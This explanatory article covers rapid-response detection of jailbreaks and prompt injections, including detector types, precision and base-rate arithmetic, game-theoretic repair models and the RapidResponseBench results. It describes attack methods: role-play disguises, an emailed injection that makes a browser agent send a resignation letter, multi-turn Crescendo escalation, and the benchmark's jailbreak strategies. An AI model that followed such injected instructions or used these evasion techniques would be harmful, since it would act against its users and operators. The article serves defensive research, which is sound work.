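# Rapid-response detection of new jailbreaks and manipulation techniques against AI systems

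## What a rapid-response detector is and how it is judged

A rapid-response detector is an automatic test that the developer of an AI system builds or retrains after someone finds a new way to manipulate the system. It scores each input, output or internal state of the system and flags those that look like the new attack. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language and that now also read email, browse the web and run code for their users. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as help with writing malicious software, and add safeguards in case the training fails. Detectors, often called classifiers, are one of these safeguards.

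### The attacks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. For example, a developer might want a homework assistant to explain methods but never give finished answers. A pupil asks for a scene from a play in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud, and the assistant writes out the whole sheet. Role-play is one common disguise. *Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, also lists coded language, unusual spellings and translation.

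In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that a model reads while doing another task, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration with an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) working in a web browser. OpenAI's automated attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter.

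The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classes jailbreaks as a kind of direct prompting attack and lists indirect prompt injection separately. A detector can look for a jailbreak in the user's own message. In an indirect injection, the user is usually the victim and their message is innocent, so the detector must examine the email or web page that contains the attack, or monitor what the agent does after reading it.

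Some jailbreaks work by persuasion over several turns, so no single message contains the whole attack. For example, a pupil might ask a homework assistant how a type of problem works in general, then for an example with similar numbers, then for one with slightly different numbers, and end up with the answer to the assigned problem without having asked for it. A detector that scores each message separately may flag none of them. Microsoft researchers described a technique of this kind, called Crescendo, in 2024. Kumari reports that they said it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges.

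### Fixed defences and updated ones

Much of the research on these attacks has aimed at a fixed defence, one that is built once and resists every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving up that aim and instead watching for new jailbreaks, then blocking each whole family of them after seeing a few examples. It based its case on several well-regarded defences that attackers had publicly broken within hours of release. The companies that sell the models have come to a similar view. Anthropic, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), called it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and OpenAI does not expect anyone ever to solve prompt injection completely.

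A rapid-response defence can respond to an attack only after it has succeeded and someone at the developer has noticed. The approach therefore suits misuse in which each successful attack does little damage, or in which an attacker needs a long series of exchanges to get anything of value. Peng and colleagues doubted that it would be enough on its own where a single answer could cause great harm. In practice, developers combine it with standing defences, which make attacks slow and difficult to find and so leave fewer to respond to. Anthropic, for example, uses detectors alongside safety training, limits on who may use a model, and later analysis of stored traffic.

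### The steps of a response

A response begins when a developer learns of an attack, whether from users, outside researchers, staff who read logs, or attacks it stages against its own product. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, a platform on which researchers submit security flaws. OpenAI's automated attacker drafts an injection, tests it against a simulation of the browser agent, and uses the record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise the draft before settling on a final version. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that laboratories listen to reports but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not promise to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these laboratories, and so writes from the perspective of those who report flaws.

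Disputes over severity are one reason developers have started to write scales for it. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4 and adds up four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone else could find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has published a first version of a similar common framework.

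The developer then describes what the detector should flag, in anything from one sentence to a long policy. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what it should not flag. Anthropic, for example, sorts cybersecurity requests into four classes: prohibited uses such as ransomware, benign uses such as debugging, and two classes of "dual use" work, which can help both attackers and defenders. Anthropic separates the two dual-use classes by how much harm the work could do. Searching a program for weaknesses can fall into either one, depending on whether other widely available models could have found the same weakness. A developer who has examples of an attack can train on them instead of writing a description, but then the examples alone define what the detector should flag.

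The third step is to assemble training data. A handful of observed attacks provides little training data, so developers have a language model write many variants of each, a practice known as jailbreak proliferation. If they have only a description of an attack, the model writes examples from that. The detector also needs benign examples that resemble attacks, such as a pupil's request for a scene about a teacher with no answer sheet in it. Without these, the detector may learn to flag harmless requests for plays.

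Training fits the detector to these examples, and the resources this takes depend on the type of detector. The developer then chooses a threshold, the score above which the detector flags an input. Each new version needs its own threshold, because scores from different versions are not on the same scale. In *PIDS-Bench*, a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) trained one detector five times, changing only the random starting point. The threshold that worked best on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The developer can choose a threshold that keeps the share of benign requests refused the same as before the update, as Peng and colleagues did with one type of detector, or one that catches a fixed share of known attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) set thresholds that caught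 80% of the attacks in the training data. On new attacks from the same source, one of their detectors caught 77% and another 68%.

A developer may also set the threshold low on purpose. Anthropic's detectors block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the detector only obtains answers within the margin, which are unlikely to do harm.
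Obtaining the harmful answers that the detector is meant to block takes a stronger jailbreak.

Once released, the detector acts on live traffic, and the developer has to decide what a flag triggers. A flag can stop the answer, alert an analyst, or send the request to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes rerouting flagged biology questions in this last way. Rerouting makes a false alarm less disruptive because the user still gets a reply.

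Developers then revise the detector, partly because attackers adapt and partly because a detector built in a hurry tends to block too much, as happened with Anthropic's fix for a bypass of its model Fable 5 in June 2026. For biology, Anthropic deliberately launched the same model with a detector that blocked nearly every question on the subject, then spent several weeks rewriting the rules, producing new training data, retraining the detector and checking the result. Anthropic argued that waiting for a precise detector would have delayed the model by weeks or months for all other users. Launching early was a reasonable trade-off for those users, but a worse one for biologists.

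### Types of detector

The simplest detectors are rules that flag any message containing certain words in a certain arrangement. These rules are quick to write and easy to inspect, but a paraphrase can defeat them.

Embedding-based classifiers sort texts by meaning instead of wording. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar content, and a small statistical model learns to distinguish the lists that come from attacks.

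A guard model is a language model that judges the inputs or outputs of another model. The developer can prompt it with a behaviour description or a few example attacks, along with the text to judge, and can then update it by editing the prompt, without any training. The developer can also fine-tune it on attacks and benign texts, which changes its parameters and lets it learn from far more examples than a prompt can hold.

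An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer while processing a request. According to Kumari, OpenAI is developing probes that can interrupt an answer while the model is still producing it. The builder has to choose which layer to read. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that the layers that best separate harmful from harmless requests differ between models and even between prompts to the same model. The paper also lists other families of detectors, including ones that alter an input slightly and check whether the model's responses stay consistent.

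### Three meanings of "fast"

Researchers and companies call a detector fast in three senses. It may need few examples of a new attack, it may take little computing time to train or to check each request, or it may be working in the product within days or hours of an attack's discovery. The third sense is response time in the strict sense of the term.

The number of examples a detector needs, the computing it uses per request and the time it takes to deploy must be measured separately. A prompted guard model can be given a new attack description in minutes, but it runs a language model on every request, which may take far more computing than a pattern rule. A probe adds almost no computing time but may still need hundreds of examples. A method that learns from one example can still take weeks to deploy while people debate the attack's severity, write the description and test for false alarms.

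*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports the first two separately. Its two detectors, built for models that accept images as well as text, failed on a set of multi-turn attacks when trained without any examples of them, but improved sharply with 5 to 10 examples. They took at most 5.5% as long to run as the model they protected. The examples came from a finished dataset, so the experiment did not include finding and labelling the attacks, which takes up much of the calendar time.

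### Recall, false positives and the measures built on them

Recall is the share of attacks that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags. Lowering the detector's threshold for flagging an input raises both. A reported recall of 95% is therefore nearly meaningless without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags everything has 100% recall.

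AUROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign input. A detector that scores at random gets 0.5, and one that scores every attack above every benign input gets 1. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has picked a threshold, but it also gives weight to thresholds that no one would use, such as ones that block a third of benign inputs.

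The attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful answer. It describes the whole system, since an attack that slips past the detector may still fail because the model refuses. If flagged requests get no answer, then

attack success rate = (1 − recall) × share of unflagged attacks that the model complies with.

If a detector has 90% recall and the model refuses half of the attacks that get through, the attack success rate is 5%. A person, or more often another model, must also judge which answers are harmful, and a lenient judge lowers the rate. Shire and Kim instead count an attack as successful whenever the detector misses it, whatever the model then does, because they want to measure the detector alone. Their figures are therefore not comparable to attack success rates for a full system.

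### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 benign requests and 100 attacks a day, and its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 90 of the attacks and 10,000 of the benign requests. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are attacks, is therefore 0.9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% raises the precision to 8.3%.

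| False positive rate | Attacks flagged | Benign requests flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

Better recall would hardly help. If the detector in the top row caught all 100 attacks, the share of real alarms would rise from 0.9% to 1.0%. The general formula, with *p* for the share of attacks in the traffic, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate, is

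precision = *p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

When *p* is tiny, precision depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with it.

Stefan Axelsson argued in a 2000 paper that systems for detecting computer break-ins need a very low false alarm rate to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) traces the point to that paper and finds that the field still had no clear idea how low that rate must be. For jailbreaks, *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) accordingly judges detectors by their recall at a small fixed false positive rate, such as 0.1%.

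AUROC does not reflect any of this, because it compares attacks with benign inputs pair by pair and does not depend on how many there are of each. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the effect on precision for detectors that read the record of an agent's actions for signs that an injection has taken over the agent. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at the threshold fixed in training, and with attacks in 2% of sessions, its precision was only 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for each true one. Its precision would be even lower at the 0.01% attack rate in the example above.

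Precision also depends on the kind of benign traffic. The same detector's precision at 2% was 0.117 when all the benign sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them were chosen to look like attacks. A false positive rate measured on easy benign sessions will therefore be too low for a detector that will face harder ones.

Very low false-alarm rates are also difficult to measure. Another detector in the study raised no false alarms on 825 benign sessions, but Abbasi and colleagues note that with a sample of that size, the true rate could be as high as 0.4%. On a million benign requests a day, that would mean 4,000 false alarms. A developer who has to respond within days may have plenty of ordinary traffic to test on, but little time to check which flagged requests were really harmless.

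The precision a detector needs depends on what happens after an alarm. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through similar figures for fraud by imitated voices and faces, observes that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a call back to the customer before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call. It also suggests checking only at high-stakes points, which raises the share of attacks among the cases checked. If attacks made up 0.1% of those cases, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would reach 8.3% precision, the same gain as cutting false positives tenfold.

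A second, slower detector that examines only what the first one flags has a comparable effect. If it had the same two rates as the first detector and its errors were unrelated, it would reduce the 10,090 alarms in the example to 81 real ones and 100 false ones. But two detectors trained on similar data tend to misclassify the same requests, so the actual gain is likely to be smaller.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

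All these figures hold for the data they were measured on. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it is used on, and it can arise in three places.

Attacks can change when someone rewords a known jailbreak, applies it to a new subject, or invents a technique outside the known families. The detector's recall then falls, while its false positive rate stays the same. Attackers make these changes deliberately, partly to evade new detectors.

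The benign traffic can change without any attacker involved. For example, harmless requests may begin to resemble the attacks in the training data if the homework assistant gains users in another country or a drama teacher asks a class to write a scene. The false positive rate then rises while recall stays the same. In the example above, a rise from 0.1% to 1% would mean 9,000 more blocked requests a day.

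A developer may retrain or replace the model that a detector protects. If the detector reads only the user's text, its scores won't change, but attacks that the old model would have refused may work on the new one, so the attack success rate can rise even if recall stays the same. An activation probe is more vulnerable to the change because it reads the model's internal activations, which may not mean the same thing after retraining. A rapid response can itself include retraining. For example, OpenAI responds to newly found injections partly by training its browser agent to ignore them. Any probe fitted to the old version of an agent has to be checked again on the new one.

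## What mathematical models say about responding quickly

After finding a new jailbreak, a developer can release a rough detector the next day or spend two weeks on a better one. The simplest models compare these choices with basic arithmetic. More complex models also include fixes that stop many attacks at once and attackers who react to the defence. None of these models is based on data from real attackers, so they are more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting results.

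### A 30-day comparison

Suppose the service from the earlier example receives 1,000,000 benign requests and 100 attacks a day, and every attack uses the same new jailbreak. A quickly built detector is ready after day 1, with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 2%. A carefully built one is ready after day 14, with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. These figures are illustrative.

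| Plan | Missed attacks in 30 days | False alarms in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Careful detector only | 1,480 | 32,000 |
| Fast detector only | 970 | 580,000 |
| Fast detector, then careful | 570 | 292,000 |
| Fast detector, then careful, with attackers adapting after day 5 | 1,020 | 292,000 |

With the careful detector alone, 1,400 attacks get through in the first 14 days and five a day after that. Using the fast detector as a stopgap cuts the total from 1,480 to 570 but causes about nine times as many false alarms.

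The last row assumes that attackers learn to evade the fast detector, so its recall falls to 20% after day 5. Used as a stopgap, the fast detector then stops 460 attacks that would otherwise have got through, instead of 910. A developer who kept it for the whole month under these conditions would miss 2,220 attacks, 740 more than if the developer had released nothing until the careful detector was ready.

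The careful detector's accuracy has no effect on the choice between waiting and using a stopgap, because the developer uses it from day 15 either way. The difference comes from the 13 days in between. If attackers do not adapt, the fast detector stops 13 × 100 × 0.7 = 910 attacks in that time and raises 13 × 1,000,000 × 0.02 = 260,000 false alarms, or 286 for each attack it stops. The number of days cancels out of this ratio:

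false alarms per attack stopped = (benign requests per day × false positive rate) / (attacks per day × recall).

A fast detector with a false positive rate of 0.2% would reduce the number of false alarms per attack to 29. The adaptation in the last row raises the number to 565. Whether 286 false alarms per attack is acceptable depends largely on what a flag triggers.

The calculation favors the stopgap because it assumes that work on the fast detector does not delay the careful one, though it may if the same people build both. Each day of delay lets through 25 more attacks, or 75 once attackers have adapted. At the higher rate, a week's delay would cancel the stopgap's whole benefit.

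The comparison also depends on the 30-day limit. Without adaptation, the fast detector alone misses fewer attacks in total over the first 50 days, after which the careful detector's higher recall puts it ahead. The constant rate of 100 attacks a day is another simplification. If a jailbreak spreads widely in its first week and then loses popularity, most of the attacks will come while only the fast detector is available.

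### Repairing one attack or a whole family

The recall figures above rest on assumptions about how much of an attack family each detector covers. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) examines that coverage as part of a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender invests in finding and repairing weaknesses, and the attacker sees that investment and decides how hard to search for a way in. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

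Majumdar and Chavan work out how long the defender needs to repair everything before they add the attacker's choice. In each round of their process, testing or an incident report reveals some attacks that still work, and the defender makes repairs to stop them before the next round. A patch region is a family of attacks that the same repair can stop. For the homework assistant, one region might contain every request for fiction in which a character reads out the answer sheet. A repair that blocks only the scene with the teacher would still let through the film script and the bedtime story.

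Suppose that *N* attacks work at the start and that each round tests one of the *N* at random, including those that the defender has already repaired. When *k* attacks remain open, a round has a *k*/*N* chance of hitting one of them, so the average wait for the next repair is *N*/*k* rounds. Adding up the waits as *k* falls from *N* to 1 gives

average rounds until full repair = *N* × H(*N*), where H(*N*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*.

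For 100 attacks, completing all the repairs takes about 519 rounds on average. The first 50 repairs take only about 69 rounds. The last one takes 100 rounds on average, because by then nearly every test uses an attack that no longer works.

Now suppose the 100 attacks fall into ten separate regions of ten, and that finding any one attack lets the defender close its whole region. The same formula, with 10 in place of 100, gives about 29 rounds for full repair. Closing whole regions therefore makes repair roughly 18 times faster, with no increase in the speed of testing. Developers use jailbreak proliferation to get this benefit from a single observed attack. Peng and colleagues found experimentally that the protection extended to unseen variants, though less well for some types of detector than for others.

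The formula counts only attacks, so it leaves out the main drawback of a broad repair, which is that it also blocks harmless requests. A detector that blocked every story with a teacher in it would close the region at once, but it would also block students who wanted help writing such a story for drama homework.

Regions also differ in how easy they are to find. Majumdar and Chavan show that the average time to full repair is at most the sum of 1/*η* over all regions, where *η* is the chance that a round finds an open attack in a given region. If testing reaches one region only once in 1,000 rounds, that region will stay open for about 1,000 rounds on average, however quickly the defender repairs the others. Repairs that sometimes fail add less delay. If each attempt closed its region only half the time, the ten-region example would take about 59 rounds instead of 29, provided failed attempts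 did not undo earlier repairs.

### Where real attackers break the assumptions

Full repair is eventually certain only if testing always has some chance of finding each attack that still works, repairs succeed, and later updates do not undo them. The figures of 519 and 29 also depend on every attack being equally likely to turn up. Real attackers can interfere with most of these conditions.

Attackers can choose attacks that the developer is unlikely to see. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and uses it sparingly may bring the chance of discovery close to zero. In the model, even if this chance shrinks over time, the repair will still come eventually, but only if the chances over all future rounds add up to infinity. Majumdar and Chavan point out that an organization can have a method that can find an attack but use it too rarely to meet that condition.

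Attackers can also work around a repair. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents attacked and repaired vulnerable software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. In one of them, a test confirmed that the original exploit no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and broke in again. The rounds belonged to continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials. The result probably overstates the problem for AI detectors, because outsiders cannot usually read a detector as they can read a program's source code, although they can still send it prompts and see which ones get through.

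*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game model of AI releases and software security, includes attackers who study a published patch to learn about the flaw it fixes. In its simulations, this kind of attack disappears once patches reach vulnerable systems quickly enough. The developer of an online AI service has an advantage here, because it can update a detector for all its users at once. In the same model, each defensive step is more likely to succeed than each offensive one, but the defender has to complete more steps, which cancels out the higher success rate. For a jailbreak detector, those steps include labelling examples and testing for false alarms.

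Retraining a model against the newest jailbreak can weaken its resistance to an older one, so a repair may not last even if attackers do nothing to undo it. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and benign prompts, and accepting an updated filter only if it blocks all of the attacks and none of the benign prompts. They built a small version of this check using Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. Passing the check confirms that a filter blocks the stored attacks, but an untested paraphrase could still work.

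The set of possible attacks also grows, for instance when a developer allows longer conversations or connects a model to new tools. Under similar conditions, Majumdar and Chavan prove that each attack still gets repaired eventually, even though some attack may be open at every moment. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue waiting for repair. Under its main model of attacker behaviour, the expected number of exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and the capacity to patch them. A developer gains little from learning to build detectors in an hour if it still takes months to notice new jailbreaks.

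### Vassilev's argument against fixed guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, May 2026) that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. He adapts the incompleteness theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements without a proof.

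Vassilev models guardrails as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of it. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless text. The statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

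Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of these prompts. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all proofs, stop at the first case the checker accepts, and output that prompt. Apart from a fixed part, this program only has to store the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, it would therefore be shorter than *n* bits and would output a prompt that no program of that length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

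The weakest part of Vassilev's argument is the last step, which concludes that some harmful prompt will always evade the guardrails. The checker cannot verify a statement about the length of the programs that output a prompt, but a filter can block a harmful prompt without knowing anything about that length. A finite filter that refuses everything lets no prompt through, so the conclusion can only hold for systems that must also answer legitimate requests. Vassilev's less formal point about language may be more persuasive. Guardrails have to interpret what a user means, and people can disguise a harmful request in a practically unlimited number of ambiguous wordings.

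Real models limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second version of the theorem for this case and notes that there are still far too many prompts to test them all. In principle, though, a defender could cover a finite set completely, as in Majumdar and Chavan's repair process. They resolve the apparent conflict by specifying which attacks and defences each claim covers. If the set of attacks is unlimited, every version of the guardrails can have a gap even though each particular attack is eventually blocked.

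Even if the argument is correct, a developer cannot use it to estimate how often attacks will succeed or how much effort they will take. It would apply equally to a system that anyone could break in five minutes and to one that would take a skilled team a year. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a related limit for gatekeepers that check AI-written programs before they run, and states that its theorems give no probability of harm. Simulations on 2.2 million random programs showed that the difficult cases seldom arise by chance, which is only partly reassuring for a developer whose opponents look for them on purpose.

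Vassilev's proof also gives attackers no method for finding the prompt that works, which is why he favours continuous updates. A prompt that defeats the old guardrails may fail against the new ones, so attackers may have to search again after each update. He recommends continually looking for new adversarial prompts and updating the guardrails to cover them. In its announcement of the paper, NIST adds a third element, limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. Vassilev claims that updating may be effective, but does not prove that it will achieve this.

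### When faster repair deters attackers

The Stackelberg game is a more exact version of the idea that defenders can make attacks unprofitable. The defender first invests in finding and fixing weaknesses before anyone exploits them, at rate *m*, and in repairing a weakness after a successful attack, at rate *μ*. The attacker observes both rates and chooses how hard to search. If the attacker finds the weakness first, it profits until the defender repairs the weakness, which takes 1/*μ* on average.

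The attacker's best choice is to stay away when

*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*,

where *v* is the value of a working exploit per unit of time, *r* is how productive the attacker's search is, and *c* is the cost of each unit of effort. If the right-hand side is 4 and both rates start at 1, the defender can deter the attack by doubling both rates or by quadrupling either one. Rapid response can therefore discourage attacks that it could not have prevented, because it leaves a successful attacker less time to profit.

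Investing in faster repair can be worthwhile even when it does not deter attacks. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical examples, a defender that could invest only in discovery had a 58% chance of compromise and an expected compromise time of 0.58 units. A defender that could also invest in repair had the same 58% chance but cut the expected time to 0.25. They chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to attack data. They also find that in some cases the defender does better to accept continued attacks than to invest enough to deter them fully.

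In this game, a repair ends the compromise completely, but the fast detector in the 30-day comparison misses 30% of attacks even before anyone adapts to it. A developer who puts such a detector's release time into the formula will overestimate how much it deters attackers.

### When a delay is tolerable

The game also assumes that an attacker gains more the longer an exploit works, as someone who needs weeks of help from a jailbroken model would. The assumption fails for an attacker who needs only one answer, and a delay in responding is much more dangerous in that case.

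*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) simulates the slower kind of threat. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a set limit. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who must spend at least two weeks, and perhaps months, on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. In the simulation, attempts begin at random times, and each attempt's chance of success grows with the time the person has spent on it. Safeguards slow people down because evading them takes time. On a chosen date, a universal jailbreak that works on any question appears, and every attempt under way continues from its current point as fast as it would with an unprotected model.

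With the example settings, the risk exceeded the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. A developer who responded within one month would be in time, even if no repair worked and the developer could only restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and the one-month response time is an arbitrary choice. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not lead more people to make an attempt, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is public and easy to use.

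The margin disappears if the harm takes only a few days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would then be too slow, and they leave open the problem of threats that develop faster than a developer can update its safeguards. Peng and colleagues note that a developer may get an early warning if people try a new technique on something minor, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. The warning is most useful when the people who discover jailbreaks are mostly well-meaning and use techniques similar to those of malicious users.

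When a single answer is enough to cause great harm, the choice between the plans in the 30-day comparison hardly matters. All of them let through 100 attacks on the first day, and even the careful detector misses five a day once it is running. Developers need protection against such requests before the attack, such as a standing detector with a wide safety margin. They can also try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data, although Clymer and colleagues consider it an open question how well this works.

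## Experiments that start from a few observed attacks

The 30-day comparison used invented recall figures for its quickly built detector. RapidResponseBench, which Peng and colleagues released with their proposal in November 2024, measures how well such detectors work when a developer has seen only one or a few examples of a new attack.

### The design of RapidResponseBench

The benchmark simulates a developer facing six new jailbreak strategies. The developer sees a few successful attacks for each strategy, updates a defence, and then faces two sets of new attacks. One set applies the same strategies to other harmful requests, and the other also alters the strategies, as real attackers do.

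| Strategy | How it works | Altered version, kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until the target complies | Disguises sensitive words as well |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside a coding or formatting task | Hides it inside a different task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to change its rules on harmful content | Adds another instruction that favours complying |
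| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public list. Peng and colleagues used 100 requests for the observed attacks, another 100 for the first test and another 100 for the second, so a defence could not do well by memorizing requests.

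Peng and colleagues attacked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral's Mistral-7B-Instruct. Meta's guard model, Llama-Guard-2, checked each input before it reached the target. Newer models have since superseded all four. An attack counted as successful if it got past the guard and another language model judged the answer harmful. The many-shot attack never worked on GPT-4o, so they left out that combination. For the other two targets they had to adapt the attack, because Llama-Guard-2 blocked the original version every time.

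The researchers measured the effect on ordinary users by counting refusals on WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT. WildChat's creators had used automatic filters to remove inappropriate content.

### Jailbreak proliferation

All five defences in the benchmark rely on jailbreak proliferation. Peng and colleagues gave a language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model first summarized the strategy behind the jailbreak, then wrote a new prompt that applied the same strategy and structure to that request. They made 1,000 attempts per strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests. If the observed jailbreak took several turns, the model wrote a whole conversation.

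Suppose the observed jailbreak is the pupil's request for a scene in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud. The model might summarize the strategy as "a character in a story recites the answer". It could then write one request for a scene in which a teacher dictates a finished history essay, and another for a scene in which a teacher works through every step of a physics problem. A detector trained on many such prompts should learn to recognize requests that use a character to recite the answer, whatever the homework subject.

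Proliferation resembles automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for ways to attack another, but proliferation aims to produce attacks similar to one that has already worked rather than new and varied ones.

Peng and colleagues report many variants in which the model did not reproduce the attack faithfully. In one, the model should have written a request for bomb-making instructions but instead wrote a question about how to make a device that warns a community of an emergency. If a variant like this stays in the training data, the detector learns to flag a harmless question.

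### How the five defences use the variants

For the text patterns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a regular expression (a rule that matches certain arrangements of characters) for each attack and variant. When a pattern missed its attack or matched a benign request, Claude received that feedback and tried again, up to five times. The finished detector flags any input that matches at least one pattern.

The embedding classifier learns from the attacks, the variants and 6,000 benign requests. Each benign request counts five times as much as each attack, which makes the classifier less likely to flag a request.

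Two defences use Llama-Guard-2 itself. The few-shot version looks up the five known attacks or variants most similar to each incoming prompt and shows them to the guard as examples. The fine-tuned version retrains the guard on about 6,000 attacks and variants (5,000 when the target is GPT-4o) and an equal number of benign requests. To limit the compute needed for training, Peng and colleagues made only one pass through the data and adjusted a small set of added parameters. They then chose the threshold at which the system refused as many benign requests as before.

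The last defence adds a short reminder of the model's principles to the end of the prompt, rather than detecting attacks. For each known attack, Claude writes a reminder that stops the attack but still lets the model answer benign requests. When a new prompt arrives, the system finds a similar known attack and adds the reminder that worked against it.

### Results

After one example of each strategy, the fine-tuned guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. This left 0.4% of the original success rate on the same strategies and 6.4% on the altered ones, 16 times as much.

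Text patterns needed only one example to cut attack success on the same strategies more than fifteenfold, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on altered strategies. The patterns' loss is unsurprising, since even a paraphrase can defeat them. The few-shot guard lost less than either, and the added reminder sometimes worked better on the altered strategies than on the originals. Most defences improved as they saw more examples.

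Peng and colleagues also tested how much of the effect came from proliferation. Without it, the average attack success rate across both tests was 12% against a guard fine-tuned on one example per strategy. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. They repeated the observed jailbreaks in the training set without proliferation to make it equally large, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples rather than their number.

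Proliferation helped the other defences less. It roughly halved the success rates of attacks against the text patterns and the embedding classifier. Without variants, the added reminder worked better than the text patterns and the fine-tuned guard, but variants barely improved it, and it ended up behind both defences. A developer who can't produce variants might therefore choose a different defence from one who can.

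The capability of the model that writes the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) lowered the success rate of attacks against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though models in between did not always follow the trend. The other defences hardly benefited from a stronger model.

All five defences refused more benign WildChat requests than the original system did, but Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned guard's increase was minimal, which they took as a sign that it had become better at telling jailbreaks from ordinary requests rather than just flagging more of everything.

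### Reasons for caution

The benign refusal result is the least convincing part of the experiment. Peng and colleagues trained the guard on WildChat requests, set its threshold using the training data, and then measured refusals on WildChat again. They acknowledge that the good result probably comes partly from the guard adapting to this kind of traffic, which Llama-Guard-2 had most likely not seen before. The filtering also removed many of the requests a detector would be most likely to flag by mistake. A novelist's question about poisons or a nurse's question about overdoses would have been a harder test.

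The data may also have made the attacks easier to catch. Every harmful request came from AdvBench and every benign one from WildChat, so a detector could have gained some of its accuracy by learning how the two collections differ. The altered strategies were closely related to the observed ones, and the benchmark includes no technique unrelated to all six. The 99.6% figure is also based on few cases. The first test contained about 1,700 attacks (six strategies and three models, minus one combination, with 100 requests each). Even if all of them had worked on the original system, 0.4% would be only about seven attacks.

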